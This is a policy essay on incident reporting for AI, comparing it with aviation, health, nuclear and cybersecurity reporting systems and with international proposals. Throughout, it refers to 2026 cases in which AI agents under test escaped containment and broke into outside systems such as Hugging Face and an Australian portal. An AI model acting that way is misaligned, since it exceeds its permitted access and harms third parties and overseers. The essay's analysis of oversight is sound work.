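The 91% comes from a 2015 study by the wildlife consultant Richard Dolbeer, which probably used much the same method as his 2009 paper, *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*. In the earlier paper, he picked 27 certificated airports where a biologist oversaw a well-established wildlife programme, and assumed that they reported every strike. These airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 aircraft movements (take-offs and landings). The 214 other certificated airports in the same states reported 6.50, and 281 in the remaining states reported 7.11.

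Dolbeer then assumed that the true strike rate was the same everywhere. The average reported rate across all the airports, weighted by traffic, was about 11.3, which is 39% of 29.23. Dolbeer therefore estimated that airports had reported 39% of strikes.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that all airports have the same true strike rate. An airport may hire a biologist because it has a lot of birds. In Dolbeer's figures, the 27 airports reported 4.5 times as many strikes per movement as the others in their states, and 3.6 times as many damaging strikes. Damaging strikes are harder to overlook than others, so if the whole difference were due to reporting, the gap for damaging strikes should probably be much smaller. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between airports, in which case the true reporting share was higher than 39%.

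Dolbeer also checked the FAA's database against an engine manufacturer's list of birds sucked into engines. The database included 128 of the 299 cases from 1990 to 1994, or 43%, and 247 of the 297 cases from 2004 to 2008, or 83%. Capture-recapture starts from the same kind of comparison, which doesn't require any airport to have a perfect record of strikes. But this comparison covers only engine strikes, which airlines have more reason to report than a bird that bounces off a wing.

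Much of the FAA's coverage comes from having many sources. Wei and Heim note that at least ten systems besides the main one feed its database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. Overlapping reports fill in details and make it possible to estimate what is still missing.

A regulator could copy Dolbeer's benchmark for AI by choosing a few developers that search their logs thoroughly, calculating their incidents per million agent runs, and comparing other developers' rates with theirs. The assumption that true rates are equal would be even shakier than it is for airports, because models and the limits on them differ so much.

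### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of incidents in the OECD's monitor rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). That doesn't mean AI became 50% more dangerous, because the count also depends on use and reporting:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

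Suppose use grew by 25% over those months, and the share of incidents that reached the press rose from 10% to 12%. Together, these changes would produce the whole 50% increase (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5), even if the risk of each use stayed the same. Total harm would still have risen by 25%, which matters to the people harmed and those who have to help them.

Press coverage of AI incidents can lead to more coverage. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Articles like that may lead journalists to look for more cases, and the OECD's monitor collects what journalists publish. The monitor can also list later coverage of an old event as a new entry, so its count can rise without any new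 incident.

A new duty to report also increases the number of reports. Since 2012 the FAA has required air traffic staff to report every bird strike they learn of, and in 2024 their reporting system supplied 9% of all strike reports. When the New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI take effect in January 2027, reports to governments may well increase even if AI systems behave as they did in 2026.

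The FAA can tell better reporting from growing danger fairly well because it tracks damage and bird size as well as the number of wildlife strikes reported. Its *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* shows that reported strikes at certificated airports rose from 12.70 to 41.29 per 100,000 movements between 2000 and 2024, while damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. Over the same period, the average weight of the birds in strike reports fell from 0.76 to 0.27 kilograms. The FAA concludes that the industry has become better at recording strikes by small birds, which rarely cause damage.

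The damaging strikes also show where the risk may really be growing. At general aviation airports, which mainly serve private aircraft, the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77%, from 0.26 to 0.46 per 100,000 movements. At both kinds of airport, the increase came from strikes more than 1,500 feet above the ground, where an airport's wildlife programme has little influence.

The equivalent for AI would be to track severe incidents separately and see whether the average report is becoming less serious. If reports triple while deaths and major losses stay level, better reporting is a likely explanation. But this method depends on people noticing severe events, which is less certain for AI than for aircraft. An airline will usually find a broken engine, but two of the companies that Claude broke into didn't know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

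Aviation also has a reliable measure of use. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Few besides the developers and hosting companies know how many tasks AI agents carry out. Anthropic's transcript search produced one of the few incident counts that come with a total to divide by. But that total mixes short, harmless exchanges with long hacking tests, so the resulting rate is a poor measure of the risk of either.

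## How to get candid reports from those responsible

A truthful report on the Hugging Face break-in has to disclose that OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet without permission on 26 May, and that on-call staff let the tests carry on in June. Other developers need those details to avoid the same mistake, but a lawyer suing OpenAI would look for them too. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

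Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would make a duty to report less useful.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings about the Australian breach sooner, instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. A rule requiring a short first report that the company can amend later would largely prevent such delays. It is much harder to get a company to admit that its staff misjudged a warning.

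### Learning and accountability

A reporting system can aim to help others learn from a failure, or to hold someone accountable by establishing who was responsible and making them correct the problem or pay for it. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely do both, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs.

A learning system needs many reports from the people who made the mistakes, including reports of minor ones, so it offers those people confidentiality and freedom from punishment. An accountability system, by contrast, needs names, evidence and the power to impose penalties. If the agency that invites people to report their own mistakes can also fine them for what they report, they will probably stop reporting.

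Accountability still has benefits. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

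The US government's Super Intelligence Force is trying both to police AI companies and to get them to speak candidly. In October 2026 its head, Jay Clayton, said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but also called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. On 12 November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The Reuters account of the same meeting, carried by CNA, instead describes protection for critical infrastructure providers. An AI developer couldn't safely rely on either version, especially as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which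 enforces consumer protection law, sits on the task force.

### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting, which they found through a set of key articles. They then classified selected reporting systems along seven design dimensions drawn from the literature.

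The table applies the seven dimensions to two very different systems: the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, and California's SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments | Pilots and other aviation staff, to a body that doesn't regulate them | Mainly frontier developers, to a state agency |
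| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and some security |
| Stage | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then removed | Known to the state |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Shared safety lessons | Annual summary, possible fines |

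In most of the nine industries, regulators receive the mandatory reports from companies, while agencies without regulatory powers usually run the voluntary systems. People may trust these agencies more because they can't punish anyone. Regulators may also have a reason to avoid hearing about incidents that make them look bad.

Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. It could be mandatory, but Wei and Heim found a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

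Fear of being identified is a main reason individuals don't report, and it persists even in fully anonymous systems. But investigators can't question an anonymous reporter, which would be a serious handicap after an AI agent's failure, when they are likely to need the logs. A confidential system, in which only the recipient knows who reported, avoids most of this problem.

Wei and Heim also favour several channels, because different people see different failures. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. Similarly, a patient who lost a chemotherapy appointment would complain to the hospital, and the developer of the booking agent might never hear of it.

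Having too many reporting channels also causes problems. In the US, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. The Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this by taking reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies at a single contact point and forwarding them to the right agency.

The study can't show which of these designs would work for AI, because Wei and Heim looked only at US industries where reporting was already established and didn't weigh its costs against its benefits.

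### How aviation persuades pilots to report themselves

A private pilot in California once strayed briefly into restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The pilot, who tells the story in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, then reported the error to NASA.

NASA removes the pilot's name before adding such a report to its database, and returns a dated slip that proves when the pilot filed it. Nothing dramatic happened on this flight, so without the report the FAA might never have learned that the two phrases are easy to confuse.

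A pilot who reports a mistake gets limited immunity in return. The FAA can't use the report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

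The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these guarantees, to NASA's independence from the regulator, and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

In aviation, the European Union combines a duty to report with protection for those who do. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to report specified safety events within 72 hours. It also sets out the principle of "just culture", under which staff aren't punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers generally can't penalise staff on the basis of their reports. A law on AI could likewise require near-miss reports without imposing fines for the near misses themselves.

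### Where reporting has failed

The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its reporting system on aviation's and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Having a neutral body receive the reports is evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in reporting.

Hospitals see problems with medical devices, but they rarely reported them when they had no duty to. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious the problem, the less likely the hospital was to report it. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990, for deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers' mandatory reports still make up an estimated 90% of the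 FDA's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite.

AI shares some of both problems. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. Aviation unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. General-purpose AI also causes harm in hospitals, banks and schools, so the people who see its failures often don't work for the developer. For these reasons, Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily.

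### Proposals for AI

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national reporting hub. The hub would be part of NIST, because NIST works closely with companies and doesn't enforce rules against them. People filing reports could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and the form would require as little information as possible. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

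Croxton and colleagues would let the hub pass reports to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which could undermine the promise of confidentiality. They propose steps to minimise retribution against organisations that come forward, but don't specify them. NIST's neutrality is also less certain than it was in 2024. It belongs to the Commerce Department, where officials at the federal AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

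CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of incidents outside the mandatory rules, and a channel for the public, journalists and watchdogs. It argues against relying on one kind of report, noting that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. A central authority would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own field, and a separate agency would investigate significant incidents.

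This arrangement lets each channel have its own rules, which fits Wei and Heim's finding that learning and accountability usually need different systems. But CSET's summary doesn't explain how to keep evidence from the voluntary channel from reaching a regulator.

GovAI concentrates on frontier developers and takes account of the break-ins of 2026. Besides extending mandatory reporting to near misses and internal use, its September brief recommends that policymakers:

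- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions
- specify which data developers must preserve
- test safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

METR's inquiry at OpenAI was voluntary and covered only the week that OpenAI had chosen. Independent investigation would address this weakness. In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate or fine anyone. It lets the companies involved take part, and access to information about the incident gives them a reason to. US law keeps the Board's own conclusions out of civil suits for damages. An equivalent for AI would need the power to demand logs, because companies could otherwise set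 the terms of an investigation by threatening not to take part.

In August 2026, technology companies proposed a reporting exchange called SAFE. Its members would report unauthorised access to outside systems and certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve prompts, tool calls and credentials as evidence. Developers would have to report an incident even if they believed their agent was in a simulation, so the rules would have covered Anthropic's break-ins. But TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* points out that SAFE lacks the legal immunity and the neutral, NASA-style custodian that make pilots willing to admit mistakes.

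### Whether safe harbours protect negligence

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a candid report won't be used against the reporter, or will be used only in limited ways. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, which forces parties to a lawsuit to hand over documents. These are individual doctors' predictions about their own behaviour, so they're only a rough guide to how AI companies would behave.

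Critics worry that a careless company could escape the consequences by filing a prompt report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, argues that the framework's effectiveness depends on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argue that people injured by AI products need to be able to hold the companies accountable.

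The effect of a safe harbour for incident reports depends on what it covers. Suppose a hospital reports that its AI booking agent cancelled fourteen chemotherapy sessions, and the law protects only the report. A patient could still sue the hospital using the cancelled bookings, the agent's logs and a clerk's testimony, but couldn't use the report as an admission of fault. The hospital's legal position would be much the same whether or not it reported, so it would have less reason to keep quiet.

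IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour of this kind, limited to liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a much broader bargain, in which companies receive immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosures. Such immunity could leave the patient with no claim at all, and the critics' objection applies fully to it.

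Even a narrow safe harbour needs a rule for evidence that no one would have found without the report. If a regulator can demand the logs a report mentions, the company has still exposed itself by reporting. But if the law protects those logs, a company could shield damaging evidence just by mentioning it in a report. A reasonable compromise would let victims and regulators use the underlying records, but reduce or waive fines for companies that report promptly.

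Removing names from reports won't help much, because there are only about five frontier labs by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, and many readers could guess which one a report described.

Aviation's conditions could help exclude the worst cases from protection. If the 10-day limit had applied to OpenAI from its first sighting on 26 May, the company would have had to report by 5 June to qualify. A report by then might have prevented the break-in. If the rules also excluded break-ins at other companies, as aviation's exclude accidents, OpenAI could not have gained protection for this one by reporting it in July.

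A safe harbour also gives companies little reason to report if they face little liability to begin with. Fischer and Presta write that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others, partly because the main US computer crime law requires intent. New York's attorney general nevertheless plans to seek civil remedies under that law, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. No safe harbour protects a company from embarrassment, so some would probably stay silent unless they thought someone else would report the incident.

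### Employees who speak up

Hiding an incident is riskier for a company if its employees might reveal it as whistleblowers. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the law offered little protection, because ordinary whistleblower rules cover people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried AI staff weren't yet illegal. Keeping quiet about the break-ins of 2026 would clearly have broken a reporting law in only a few cases, so an employee who revealed one might also have lacked protection.

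The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety, or breaches of federal law. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California's SB 53 already protects some staff, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Its main protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happened to see an agent on the internet might not qualify.

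In September 2026, New York's attorney general opened a confidential portal for AI workers (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). The portal is an accountability channel because the office that receives the complaints can sue. It could still encourage candour elsewhere, because a company that expects an employee to come forward has good reason to report first. But it could also lead managers to tell fewer colleagues about safety problems, which would make those problems harder to fix.

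Outside researchers may need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for third parties who evaluate AI models, so that the public doesn't depend only on what developers disclose.

### Reports that would help an attacker

A detailed report of an attack can show others how to repeat it. Wei and Heim note that developers can patch ordinary security flaws, whereas AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A published method for bypassing a model's limits may therefore keep working for a long time. Experts who contributed to the study by Pustozerova and colleagues also warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system, which would hold information about many companies' weaknesses in one place.

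Most proposals deal with this by giving different readers different versions of a report. Croxton and colleagues would let only government agencies see sensitive technical details. Companies that agreed to share a redacted version of their reports would get fuller access to everyone else's. SAFE's members would send a confidential report within four business days and publish a factual account within 30 days "when appropriate".

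Some leading developers have an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details of how they use it. In the US, such exchanges also depend on a 2015 law that protects companies when they voluntarily share information about cyber threats. The law was due to lapse in early December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

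Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because a company that claims one may be protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a defect. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product safety problems from the public. The body that receives a report should therefore decide what to remove from the public version, after hearing the company's objections.

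That decision will often be harder than in aviation. NASA could warn pilots about the confusing radio call without naming anyone. With AI, the details that show other developers how an agent escaped may also show an attacker how to repeat it. Delaying publication gives developers time to fix a faulty server, but it helps less when the weakness is in the model and nobody knows how to remove it.

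## Who would run a shared international system

No worldwide treaty required OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia when one of OpenAI's agents broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal, and no international body is responsible for receiving and relaying such warnings. Between September and November 2026, scientists, governments and AI companies proposed several ways to fill this gap. Most of the proposals leave open who would run the system and what it could require.

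### The proposals

The scientists' plan is the most specific. On 13 October, researchers including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of containment failures. Companies would have to report to the body, and the reports would eventually become public, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. For now, the letter advises developers to disconnect such models from the internet ("air-gap" them) by default. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and by 19 October there were 499, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

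A registry of containment failures would cover the Hugging Face break-in and the ones Anthropic disclosed. It probably wouldn't cover the false murder tip in Philadelphia, because Claude was meant to have web access during that test and so hadn't escaped containment.

Three weeks earlier, the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched a declaration at the United Nations (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It urges governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

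Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the declaration at launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), though news reports often describe it as a declaration by 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the declaration isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds.

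Norway and Finland have proposed an international body to oversee AI development. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers something like the IAEA but doesn't want people to reject the idea just because it would sit under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre would be glad to see the G7 or the G20 take up the proposal, since both are smaller and more focused.

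UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration on the day of its launch, dpa-AFX reports. On 23 November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November, is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes promises to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports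 that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

The United States and China agreed on a narrower arrangement, a bilateral communication channel for incidents, which both announced after a summit in Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which called them "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council's, which called them "AI incidents". On 12 November the two governments were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

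| Proposal | What it would collect | From whom | Power | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' letter | Containment failures of cyber-capable models | Developers, deployers and testers | Would need laws that compel reporting | Governments; the AI researcher Yann LeCun |
| UN declaration | Serious safety incidents | Governments and regional bodies | None yet | US, China, Britain and France, at launch |
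| Guterres' framework | For countries to negotiate | For countries to negotiate | Independent oversight, undefined | Not an agreement, so nobody has signed |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents, possible losses of control | Governments and companies | None | US, China, Google and Meta |
| US–China channel | Serious incidents with each side's own models | The two governments | None beyond the agreement itself | Every other country |

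The last column matters because most frontier developers are in the US or China. If only the signatories of the UN declaration shared reports, they would mostly be reporting as victims. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists neither the US nor China among the six countries that signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris meeting.

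The American position is partly a matter of principle. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that the administration opposes any binding regulation that could hinder innovation. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the administration complained in its 2025 AI Action Plan that many international efforts had promoted burdensome rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies.

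### One incident, three routes

A shared system could take broadly three forms: a central agency, a federation of national bodies that use the same format, or hotlines between pairs of governments. A hypothetical incident shows how they differ.

Suppose a developer in California discovers that an agent it was testing has got into the control software of a Portuguese water company. The agent used a previously unknown flaw in the software, which water companies in 40 other countries also run. Nobody has been hurt and the water is still clean.

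With a **central agency**, the developer reports directly to the agency, as the scientists' letter proposes. Its duty officers check the report, tell the software's maker and warn a contact point in each of the 41 countries. This is the shortest route to everyone at risk. It is also the only one of the three options in which a single office sees reports from everywhere and could notice that two developers' agents had used the same trick.

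The developer's own government could still block the reports. In 2026 the Trump administration stopped US labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October, CNA reports. It could presumably block incident reports to an agency in Geneva or Vienna too. The agency would also hold a list of unfixed flaws, so any member state with a loyal official on the staff might be able to use one against a rival.

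In a **federation**, the developer reports to an American body, which passes the report to its counterparts abroad. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* outlines such an arrangement, in which an international body links national AI safety authorities and ensures that each adopts a minimum set of measures. The international body might later enforce these measures by making market access conditional on compliance.

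Some parts of a shared international system exist. The OECD has a common reporting form, and the Paris Call builds on an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a meeting of 36 experts, recommends national incident databases, like the one India has announced, and shared repositories that cover several countries.

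But the Portuguese case might never enter the system. Nobody was injured, so California's law wouldn't require a report unless its narrow deception clause applied. A common format doesn't help if countries have different rules about what must be reported, because the others learn only about what the developer's home country counts as an incident. The OECD form also makes the AI system's name optional, so even if a warning reached Lisbon, it might not identify the model.

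Any national body that handles a report can block or delay it. An intelligence agency, for example, might ask its government to hold back a warning about a flaw while the agency exploited it. But no single office holds all the information, so a leak or a corrupt official does less damage than it would at a central agency.

With a **hotline**, the White House calls Beijing. It has good reason to if Chinese water companies also use the software, because Chinese investigators might otherwise find an American AI agent in their systems and take it for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named preventing misunderstandings as one aim of the talks with China, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

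A hotline call between two countries could take minutes, but it would leave out others, such as Portugal. Connecting all 42 countries in the example (the US and the 41 that use the software) in pairs would take 861 hotlines (42 × 41 / 2). Either side can also decline to answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers.

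A government could also abuse a hotline by deliberately attacking another country and then calling to blame a runaway agent. The other government could not quickly check this claim, because any evidence of whether someone instructed the agent would be in the developer's transcripts.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, would have each government report any AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs more than $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. Governments would send reports through existing secure contact points, describing the model, the failure, its impact, and whether the failure has been contained. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, with no penalties.

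The memo's deadline is 48 hours from the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have missed it in 2026 because neither knew within that time that it had anything to report. A deadline that runs from discovery would be more realistic, but it would give developers a reason not to look for incidents unless the rules also required them to search their logs.

A federation is probably the easiest of the three to start, since countries can join one at a time and keep control of their own data. It warns everyone who runs the faulty software, but two nuclear powers would still need a hotline for the hours when they might misread what they see.

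### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and bomb tests

States already run warning systems for other dangers that cross borders, and their record shows when governments tell the truth.

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April. By then, radiation from the explosion had set off alarms at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

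The Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and say what happened, when and where. The Convention sets no deadline in hours. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to.

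States have a reason to comply because other countries can detect the radiation from an accident. Sweden would have known about Chernobyl whatever Moscow said. But detection doesn't always make a state admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

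AI incidents meet only half of this condition. An agent that breaks into a foreign company leaves traces there, but they may not show who was running it. Hugging Face had a detailed record of its intruder and still couldn't tell whose it was. A government that kept quiet about a similar break-in would have a much better chance of concealing the source than the Soviet Union had.

Disease is a closer parallel. Countries rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak, whose early spread China had concealed. Under the Regulations, health officials ask four questions about an unusual event:

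- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The country has 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the WHO.

The WHO can collect reports from journalists, doctors and anyone else without waiting for the government. It can then ask the country to verify them, and the country must send a first reply within 24 hours. This is roughly how the WHO learned about Covid-19. On 31 December 2019 it picked up a notice from Wuhan's health authorities about a cluster of pneumonia. It asked China for information the next day and received some on 3 January. But it couldn't enter the country or see patient records without permission. Chinese laboratories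 had also sequenced the virus more than a week before anyone published its genome on 11 January.

Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021 South Africa announced the Omicron variant within days of identifying it, and dozens of countries quickly banned flights from southern Africa. Health ministers elsewhere would have seen that staying silent could spare their own countries such bans, at least in the short run.

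An AI developer and its government face much the same choice about whether to report an incident. Reporting promptly may lead to lawsuits, foreign investigations and perhaps a ban on the product, while a competitor that says nothing keeps selling. A promise not to punish reporting itself, like the one pilots have, wouldn't stop other countries from restricting the product.

The WHO's power to ask governments about unofficial reports would work well for AI incidents. Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, four days before anyone linked the break-in to OpenAI. That day, an international body could have asked every government to have its AI developers search their logs for contact with Hugging Face's servers. This might have revealed the link to OpenAI up to four days sooner and led Anthropic to start its own search a week earlier.

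The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses a monitoring network to detect nuclear tests, so no one has to report them. The planned network has 337 stations and laboratories, which monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Stations send data to Vienna continuously, and the first automatic list of events is ready within about two hours. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

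The treaty has never come into force, because several of the states that must ratify it, including the US and China, haven't. States built most of the network anyway, and an AI warning system could likewise start operating before a treaty. But inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, and the network relies on host countries to keep their stations sending data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data.

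AI produces no signal comparable to the ground shaking that seismic monitors detect. Counting chips comes closest, but it reveals almost nothing about what a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many AI agreements if they had substantial political will, but only with some participation from the countries under inspection. They also note that effective verification has helped bring about past agreements. If so, governments have a reason to pay for verification research now, even though no treaty needs it yet.

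### Objections

States will certainly hide some military incidents. A government that loses control of an AI agent in a weapons programme won't describe it in a registry its enemies can read. The nuclear Convention survived by leaving the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary, and an AI agreement would probably have to do the same. Missing reports do more harm with AI, because an army may use the same model as a bank, and a failure on a military network could be the first sign of a fault that affects both. A state could still report the fault without describing the mission. The US and China are working on a separate agreement about crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

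Exemptions of this kind could easily spread. If governments decide for themselves what counts as military, they can also classify an embarrassing civilian failure. A partial remedy is to let both the victim and the developer's government report incidents. In the invented case, Portugal could then report the incident even if Washington classified it.

Reports could also help rivals and attackers, depending largely on what the first warning includes. The details that let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations, such as stolen credentials, wouldn't teach a competitor how to build a better model. The Portuguese water company needs to know which software to disconnect, not how OpenAI trains its agents. The full account can follow once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. The scientists' letter allows for this delay, since it calls only for reports to become public "eventually",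 but somebody has to set a date or the full account may never be published.

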